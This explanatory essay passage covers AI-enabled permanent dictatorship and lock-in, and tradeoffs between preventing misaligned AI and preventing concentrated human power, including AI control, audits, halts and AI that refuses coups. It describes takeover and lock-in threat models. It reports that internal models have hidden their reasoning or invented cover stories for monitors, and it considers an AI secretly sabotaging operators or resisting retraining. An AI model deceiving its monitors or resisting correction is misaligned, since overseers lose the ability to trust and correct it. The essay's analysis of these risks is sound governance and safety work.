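Until now, even the most brutal regimes have been fairly short-lived. Caplan notes in an Econlib post (2005) that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and asks whether totalitarian rule is inherently short-lived or the world was just lucky. His chapter argues that it was partly luck. Hitler had no serious opposition at home and might have ruled for life if he hadn't started a war he couldn't win. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, and their power was most secure when millions were starving. Change came from later leaders who were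 no longer willing to accept what total control required.

Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep such news out by isolating itself, but then it misses new ideas and falls behind, until its neighbours are strong enough to overthrow it. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer country to compare it with and no rival to overtake it.

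Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one, and 0.1% if the number didn't fall. He considered it very unlikely that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the world, so his estimates give little weight to the kinds of AI-assisted takeover described earlier.

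AI could weaken each of the usual ways in which dictatorships end:

| How regimes have ended | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies and successors change course | China after Mao | Longer life, a digital copy of the ruler, or an AI system that keeps pursuing the ruler's goals |
| The public revolts | Eastern Europe in 1989 | Automated police, or later generations designed to approve of the regime |
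| Insiders abandon the regime | The Soviet Union under Gorbachev | AI officials and soldiers whose loyalty the ruler can check |
| Foreign powers defeat it | Nazi Germany | Control of the whole world, or defences that no rival can break |

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI-run institutions could keep the same goals indefinitely. As MacAskill summarises their argument, a dominant power could do this in four steps:

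1. Write down the rules it wants to preserve, and train an AGI to understand them and have enforcing them as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce them, for example by making every police and military system obey it.
3. Store copies in many places, so that no single attack or accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that newer systems still follow the rules.

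MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on today's Supreme Court. The method would work for good rules as well as bad ones, and two countries could use it to enforce a treaty.

Rulers could also preserve their own personalities. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most of the population were AI systems, the rulers could choose what nearly everyone wanted, so they would not need to spy on people or terrorise them to prevent rebellion. Caplan likewise thought that drugs or genetic engineering might make totalitarian rule less violent. Someone who cares only about suffering might find this an improvement, but it would make recovery much less likely.

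AI systems that ruled on their own behalf could use the same methods at least as effectively, because they don't age and wouldn't have to trust another kind of mind to carry out their orders. Permanence therefore makes a human dictatorship much worse than past dictatorships, but not necessarily worse than AI takeover.

### Doubts about permanence

A regime would have to be extremely stable to last a thousand years. With a 1% chance of falling each year, it would have about a one in 23,000 chance of surviving that long. For an even chance, the yearly risk would have to be below about 0.07%. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, internal resistance and social change, and that no totalitarian state has come close to doing this.

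In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. Hanson thinks permanent lock-in would require one power to keep its values stable and impose them everywhere. He thinks only a sudden leap in one AI system's abilities is likely to produce such a power, and he doubts that leap will happen. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That is a fair objection to the word "forever", but a regime that lasted a billion years would be permanent for most purposes.

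Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he describes lock-in as a weak point in that argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Evolution is another reason to doubt that rule by a few people would last forever. Over thousands of generations, mutation and selection would change both the rulers and their subjects, and traits that helped people resist might spread. This is a good argument against a permanent family dynasty, but it is less persuasive if the rulers never die, control how people reproduce, or leave enforcement to AI systems that don't evolve.

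The AGI may be the weakest part of a plan to use AGI to enforce a dictatorship. The rulers would have to build an AGI that enforced their rules correctly even in situations nobody had imagined, and that would require solving a difficult version of the alignment problem. If they got it slightly wrong, the AGI might enforce something nobody wanted, and the dictatorship would turn into an AI takeover.

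MacAskill argues that past upheavals are a poor guide to what happens after AGI, because society could settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Death, new inventions and foreign rivals have kept societies changing, and advanced technology might remove all three. Even if that made permanent rule possible, the rulers would still have to want it, agree on what to preserve and set it up before they lost power. Nobody has shown how likely they are to do this.

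### When lock-in and a million deaths get the same score

A single severity scale can hide these differences. On the Delphi study's five-level scale, more than a million deaths and "authoritarian lock-in" both count as level 5. Saeri and colleagues warn that the two may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths.

A rough calculation supports the warning even for people who ignore future generations. Suppose a permanent dictatorship made the rest of life 2% less worth living for each of eight billion people. If a death counts as a loss of 100%, the total harm would equal that of 160 million deaths. Some philosophers would reject this calculation because it lets small losses to many people outweigh a large number of deaths.

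The top level also has no upper limit. An expert who thought lock-in would be a thousand times worse than a pandemic that killed two million people would have to put both at level 5. The study's average severity scores were 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.47 for power centralisation, but this similarity is weak evidence that experts considered a permanent dictatorship as bad as a mass killing.

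The scale didn't directly cover harm to animals or AI systems either. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems by adapting the category for human and civil rights, which several experts found difficult. Someone most worried about the suffering of digital minds would therefore need a different scale.

### From values to priorities

Suppose a good future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and rule by a few people is worth 0.3. The 0.3 can include a chance of recovery. For example, a regime with a 20% chance of giving way to a good future, and a value of 0.125 if it doesn't, would be worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

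If preventing a catastrophe leads to a good future instead, the gain is

reduction in probability × (1 − value of the catastrophe)

Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Doing the same for rule by a few gains 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. Preventing extinction isn't always the better use of money, even though extinction is worse. If the same budget could reduce either the chance of extinction by one point or the chance of rule by a few by two points, spending it on rule by a few would gain more, at 0.014. In this example, rule by a few becomes the better target once it is about 1.4 times as easy to prevent.

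Other changes matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Gain from one point less extinction | Gain from one point less rule by a few |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| The rulers are fairly kind, so their rule is worth 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| The rulers are cruel, so their rule is worth −0.5 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| An equally good civilisation probably replaces ours, so extinction is worth 0.75 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |

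The last row uses MacAskill's estimates. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of space. If both chances are 50%, the chance that another species or aliens would replace us is 75%. This estimate might apply if people used AI to create a pandemic that killed everyone. It doesn't apply if AI systems kill everyone and take over, because the value of that future depends on what the systems do with it.

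A value below 0 means that a future would be worse than extinction. The cruel dictatorship in the table has such a value, so preventing extinction could do harm if people survived only to live under it. A policy that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raised the chance of rule by a few people by the same amount would gain 0.003 if that rule was worth 0.3, but would lose 0.005 if it was worth −0.5.

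## Do measures against misaligned AI raise the risk of concentrated power, and the reverse?

A government worried about misaligned AI might bring all advanced AI development into one closely guarded project. Whoever ran the project would then control the strongest AI in the country. A government more worried about concentrated power might want everyone to have the strongest models, but then nobody could recall a model that turned out to be dangerous. Some measures avoid this conflict because the two dangers share some causes.

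### Shared causes

Both dangers depend on very capable AI. Torges points out that the abilities that would let a misaligned AI system take over could also let whoever controls an aligned one take over. For example, an AI system that can disable an army's computers and run factories without workers is dangerous whether it pursues its own goals or follows a general's orders.

A race to develop AI increases the risks of both misaligned AI and concentrated power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that competition between companies or countries encourages reckless development, and that slowing the race should reduce AI risks generally. A race leaves less time to test whether an AI system is trustworthy. It also gives leaders a reason to remove checks on their own power, as some participants in RAND's crisis games were ready to do.

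Secrecy can also raise both risks. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects the first company to build AGI to hide it for months while using it to build stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would be checking whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. These few people might easily trust a misaligned system, and if the system were aligned, they could use it to take over the government.

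Kokotajlo also explains why even a power-hungry company head would tell the president about the project. A president who first heard about it from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who was already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects foreign spies to learn what is kept from the public, just as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while it was hidden from Congress.

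### How obedient AI can help a dictator

Someone planning a coup with a misaligned AGI couldn't rely on it to carry out a plan with many steps. Making AI do what its operators want removes this obstacle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff in which alignment makes an AI takeover less likely but may make catastrophic misuse by people more likely.

Developers could in principle avoid the conflict by aligning AI with everyone it affects, not just its owners, but the usual training methods work for almost any goal. Developers can reward a model for answers that people rate highly, or adjust the internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty. The same techniques could make a model loyal to one person. A small amount of extra training can also undo earlier safety training, so the safety of even a model aligned with everyone would depend on who could retrain it.

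The conflict is clearest for *corrigible* AI, which lets people correct it or shut it down. If training gives such a system the wrong goals, its developers can fix them, but a dictator could also give it new goals. A system that held on to its goals would be harder to misuse if those goals were good, but training might give it bad ones, and then it would be harder to stop.

Partial alignment could prevent both an AI takeover and a human power grab, or it could allow both. A system might care enough about people not to seize power, yet be too unreliable for anyone to use it to seize power themselves. Or it might be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic order and still turn against its operators later.

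In a rough calculation using the earlier estimates for a world with superintelligence, solving alignment replaces an invented 50% chance of AI takeover with Torges's 23% chance of human takeover. This is an improvement unless human takeover is more than about 2.2 times as bad as AI takeover (50/23 ≈ 2.2). The case for solving alignment would be stronger if people could sometimes seize power even when it is unsolved.

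Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't recommend giving up on alignment. They favour research that adds less to the risk of misuse, such as making models behave reliably when someone tries to trick them. Another option is AI control, which means monitoring and restricting systems that nobody fully trusts. Reliability has a drawback, since a system that nobody can redirect is a problem if its goals were bad to begin with.

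### Barak's five families and the choice between control and distribution

Misalignment and dictatorship aren't the only dangers a measure can affect. In the Windows on Theory essay, Barak describes five overlapping families of bad outcome:

- **Catastrophic misuse:** people use AI for a devastating cyberattack or to make weapons of mass destruction.
- **Catastrophic misalignment:** AI systems disempower people or harm them on a massive scale.
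- **Concentrated power:** a few people come to control the United States or another democracy, through extreme wealth or by making its government authoritarian.
- **Geopolitical shift:** authoritarian countries gain control or great influence over democracies.
- **"Hot mess":** many problems combine to produce a disaster with no single cause.

Barak places possible remedies on a scale from control to distribution. Control means limiting who can use the strongest models, learn how they work or download them. Distribution means spreading access widely and requiring governments and companies to be more open about how they use AI. Fear of terrorism is a reason for control, while fear of dictatorship is a reason for distribution. Barak thinks both extremes would probably end badly, and wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks.

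Barak guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the result will be a chaotic mess. He compares this to the First World War, which became a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow the building of data centres. Companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and national security. Rumours spread about what the hidden models can do. China stops releasing its models openly and starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

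The restriction in this story is a response to misuse, but it also produces secrecy, unequal access and an arms race. The story shows why governments need to consider how rivals would react to a measure as well as its direct effects, though it doesn't show that restrictions usually backfire.

### Four strategies

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four broad strategies. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and consider loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They rate how much of each risk the strategies involve:

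| Strategy | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Private companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
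| Threat of sabotage | Countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" includes a stable world dictatorship. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and someone who thought alignment was fairly easy would change several of them. Even on these ratings, a halt is no better than light touch or sabotage at preventing bad lock-in, and its advantage comes from the other columns.

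Light-touch regulation might spread power among several companies, but Barnett and Scher are unsure that it would. One company could still grab power, and AI could still cause extreme inequality. They also doubt that this approach would last, because governments will probably step in once AI becomes important enough to national security.

Threats of sabotage work only if each country can see what its rivals are doing and respond before they achieve a breakthrough. They also don't solve misalignment. Two countries that trusted each other not to seek military dominance might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons.

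### Six measures

A strategy combines many separate measures, and these can affect AI takeover and human takeover differently:

| Measure | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| One centralised project | Could go either way | Higher |
| Restricted access to the strongest models | Probably lower, if it keeps reckless developers from getting them | Higher |
| Open weights | Probably higher, despite the help to safety research | Lower if they break a monopoly |
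| An international halt | Lower while it works | Lower while it works, unless someone captures the enforcement system |
| Outside audits | Lower | Lower |
| AI that refuses to help with power grabs | Little change, unless the AI also resists correction | Lower, unless someone retrains the AI |

### One project or several?

A single project would not have to race other companies in the same country, so it might spend more time on safety. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay about the dangers of a single project, accepts that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is decentralised.

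Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it hard to predict how a single project would affect the risk of AI takeover. Combining American computing power could give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might centralise too and catch up, and American leaders who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause. Competition also sometimes helps safety, because companies examine one another's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals.

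A single project would more clearly raise the risk of concentrated human power. It would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and no commercial pressure to sell its best systems. Fewer independent experts could discover a secret loyalty in those systems. The project would also work closely with the president, making two centres of power less independent of each other. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that centralisation would be harmful overall because of this risk.

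Supporters could answer that a better design would limit the project's power. One proposal would let the central project train the basic models but ban it from everything else, including spending its profits on political lobbying. Private companies would compete to adapt and sell the models. Forethought also considers rules of this kind, but doubts that they would be as reliable as real competition. A company has to keep up with its competitors to survive, while a project with enough power might ignore the rules.

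Barnett and Scher list seven ways a US national project could fail:

1. China overtakes it.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Technical limits stop progress.
5. The AI is misaligned.
6. Superintelligence doesn't bring a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. The people in charge fail to govern it.

The last failure is that leaders might use the AI to seize power or, conversely, might fear abuse so much that they never use it for the project's original purpose. Even a project that solves alignment can leave a few people in charge, as in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

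### Who should have the strongest models?

Restricting access to powerful AI makes it harder for terrorists to use it and for reckless developers to build on it. The restrictions also leave voters, journalists and courts with weaker AI than the people they are supposed to hold to account.

Barak prefers wide access with close monitoring. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer deciding whether to use an American model for an illegal plan. The officer may as well try if the only risk is a refusal, but may stay away if the request could expose the whole plan.

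Monitoring means storing and examining what people ask, which threatens the privacy that protects them from an oppressive government. Barak would have only AI monitors read the records, with strict rules about what they could report. This would reduce casual snooping, but a government that could change the rules could use the monitors to find its critics.

A company that releases a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone download the model and change it. This gives access to people whom a company or government might exclude, and it helps independent researchers study safety. But anyone can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the weights back. More people could also continue development during a halt to AI development. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the overall effect on the risks of misaligned AI and concentrated power is uncertain.

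Open weights are also a weaker defence against concentrated power than they seem. A developer can release one model and keep a better one private. Even if everyone has the same model, a government with a million chips can run far more copies than a newspaper with ten.

### Would a halt reduce both dangers?

One reader of Hadshar's profile of extreme power concentration complained that its list of remedies left out the best one, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to use it well. The omission matters because a ban that worked would prevent misaligned superintelligence and also stop ambitious people from using superintelligence to gain power.

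Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" first, meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed to stop dangerous AI worldwide. Countries could build one without yet agreeing to use it. Governments could monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. Chips are easier to track than ideas because training takes many of them and few companies make them. A halt might have to last for decades.

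Someone could take control of the enforcement system. A government that could shut down any data centre might exempt its own or switch off its opponents'. Barnett and Scher acknowledge some risk of this. They propose a treaty that several countries would enforce, with the same rules for all, and argue that this would be much safer than a halt imposed by a US project that had already defeated its rivals. The comparison is reasonable, but a treaty restrains a powerful country only if the others can detect cheating and do something about it.

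Barak points out that "pausing AI" could mean stopping research, the training of new models or the spread of existing ones. If companies could sell old models but not train new ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that already had nuclear weapons. Inspectors might struggle to tell safety research from work on making models more capable. Barak still thinks governments should consider a verified pause, and was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040: Plan A* combined such a pause with open research and wide use of AI.

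A halt to developing more advanced AI would leave existing AI in place. An authoritarian government doesn't need superintelligence to monitor its citizens or replace disobedient officials, so a country could become a dictatorship even while the halt prevented AI takeover.

### Outside audits

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count independent risk assessments among "uniform improvements", measures that can reduce either danger without clearly increasing the other. An auditor who examines a model's hidden goals might find a goal of gaining power for the model itself or a secret loyalty to the chief executive.

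Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally. Companies would also publish test scores for their best internal models and a *safety case* explaining why they believe they aren't endangering the public. Employees could openly criticise the safety case. Kokotajlo expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking safety. The weights would stay private, so terrorists could not download the models.

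A group of researchers this large would inevitably tell rivals something useful. Kokotajlo thinks companies and officials exaggerate this problem, because the Chinese government will probably learn most of the information through spying anyway. His argument is more convincing for test scores and safety cases than for technical secrets that spies haven't yet stolen.

Audits also have to test for the right kinds of misuse. Many tests examine whether a member of the public could misuse a model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want them to cover misuse by the developers too. But even a perfect audit would not by itself prevent misuse. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, the same small group would still make the decisions, though far more people would know enough to object.

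### Should AI refuse to help with a power grab?

Developers could train AI to refuse to take part in a coup, as some soldiers have refused. Anthropic includes this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document it uses to shape its models' values. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. According to the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

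Barak supports the aim but thinks relying on a model's character is "doomed to fail". He gives three reasons. First, an AI system that could reliably stop a power grab would need more independence than he wants it to have, such as the freedom to leak classified documents. Second, it may not recognise a power grab, because an AI system in a secure facility knows only what its operators show it, while a human official can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours. Third, armed forces need predictable systems and will press for models that refuse less often. Anthropic says its constitution is for its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

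Barak would rather use AI to oversee the government. An AI monitor whose memory is erased afterwards could examine secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see, and officials couldn't hide wrongdoing from it in large volumes of paperwork. Elected representatives, not AI companies, would decide what it looked for.

Oversight can catch a harmful plan in which every task looks innocent, while an AI that refuses harmful requests might miss it. But someone has to act on what the monitor finds. If a president ignores the courts and the legislature, a report won't stop the president's AI police, though they might be stopped if the AI itself refuses orders. Using both oversight and refusal would therefore be safer than relying on only one.

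Even if an AI judged well when to refuse to help concentrate power, its developer could change what it refuses. Anthropic wrote its AI's constitution and can rewrite it, and a company head who wanted obedient AI could order a new round of training. Lawfare objects that a real constitution protects the people being ruled by limiting the ruler's power, and that Anthropic's doesn't set out to do this.

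An AI system could try to resist the retraining, but this would increase the risk from misaligned AI. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight. A model can refuse a task without breaking that rule, as long as it still lets people shut it down or retrain it. A model that secretly sabotaged a coup and fought off retraining would protect better against a dictator, but it would also override its operators on its own judgement, and nobody could correct it if that judgement was wrong.

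### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI now face several of these choices. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates over the companies' most powerful unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely. Some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others say the companies should stop training new ones.

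**AI takeover.** Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from using it and gives it fewer ways to affect the outside world, but it doesn't make the model obedient. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

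Much therefore depends on what the companies use the models for. If a misaligned model helps to build its successor, it could pass on its aims. In July, before Mills's report, Barak argued that AI research and national security are the riskiest uses, and that failures are easier to miss there than when millions of people are using a model. He concluded that a company able to make AI safe enough for those uses should also be able to release it safely. Barak works for OpenAI, which sells such models, but his argument also supports the conclusion that a model too unsafe to release may be too unsafe to use for building the next one, and acting on that would cost OpenAI money.

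Internal use gives a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI, which *AI-enabled coups* identifies as a risk factor for human takeover. Everyone else would have weaker AI and might not know how far behind they were. According to Mills, companies could still offer products based on the models for business, science and mathematics. This would share some of the benefits, but the companies would choose who got them. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI can act as a check on each other. That protection would disappear if one of them pulled far ahead or if both worked closely with the same president.

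If every leading company stopped training, new models would not increase either danger. The companies would still have the powerful models they had already trained, so they would also need rules for using them.

A company could instead withhold a model from the public while giving outside auditors, courts and legislators monitored access to it. This would keep the weights away from criminals and let outsiders check the model and its owners. This arrangement would work better if the auditors could stop the company from using the model, not just report a problem.

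Cotra proposes a law that would make companies sell every model they use internally. A company that considered a model too dangerous to sell would also have to stop using it, which would reduce the risks from both misaligned AI and concentrated power. But a company that didn't want to give up its best model might release it anyway, and some employees already fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.
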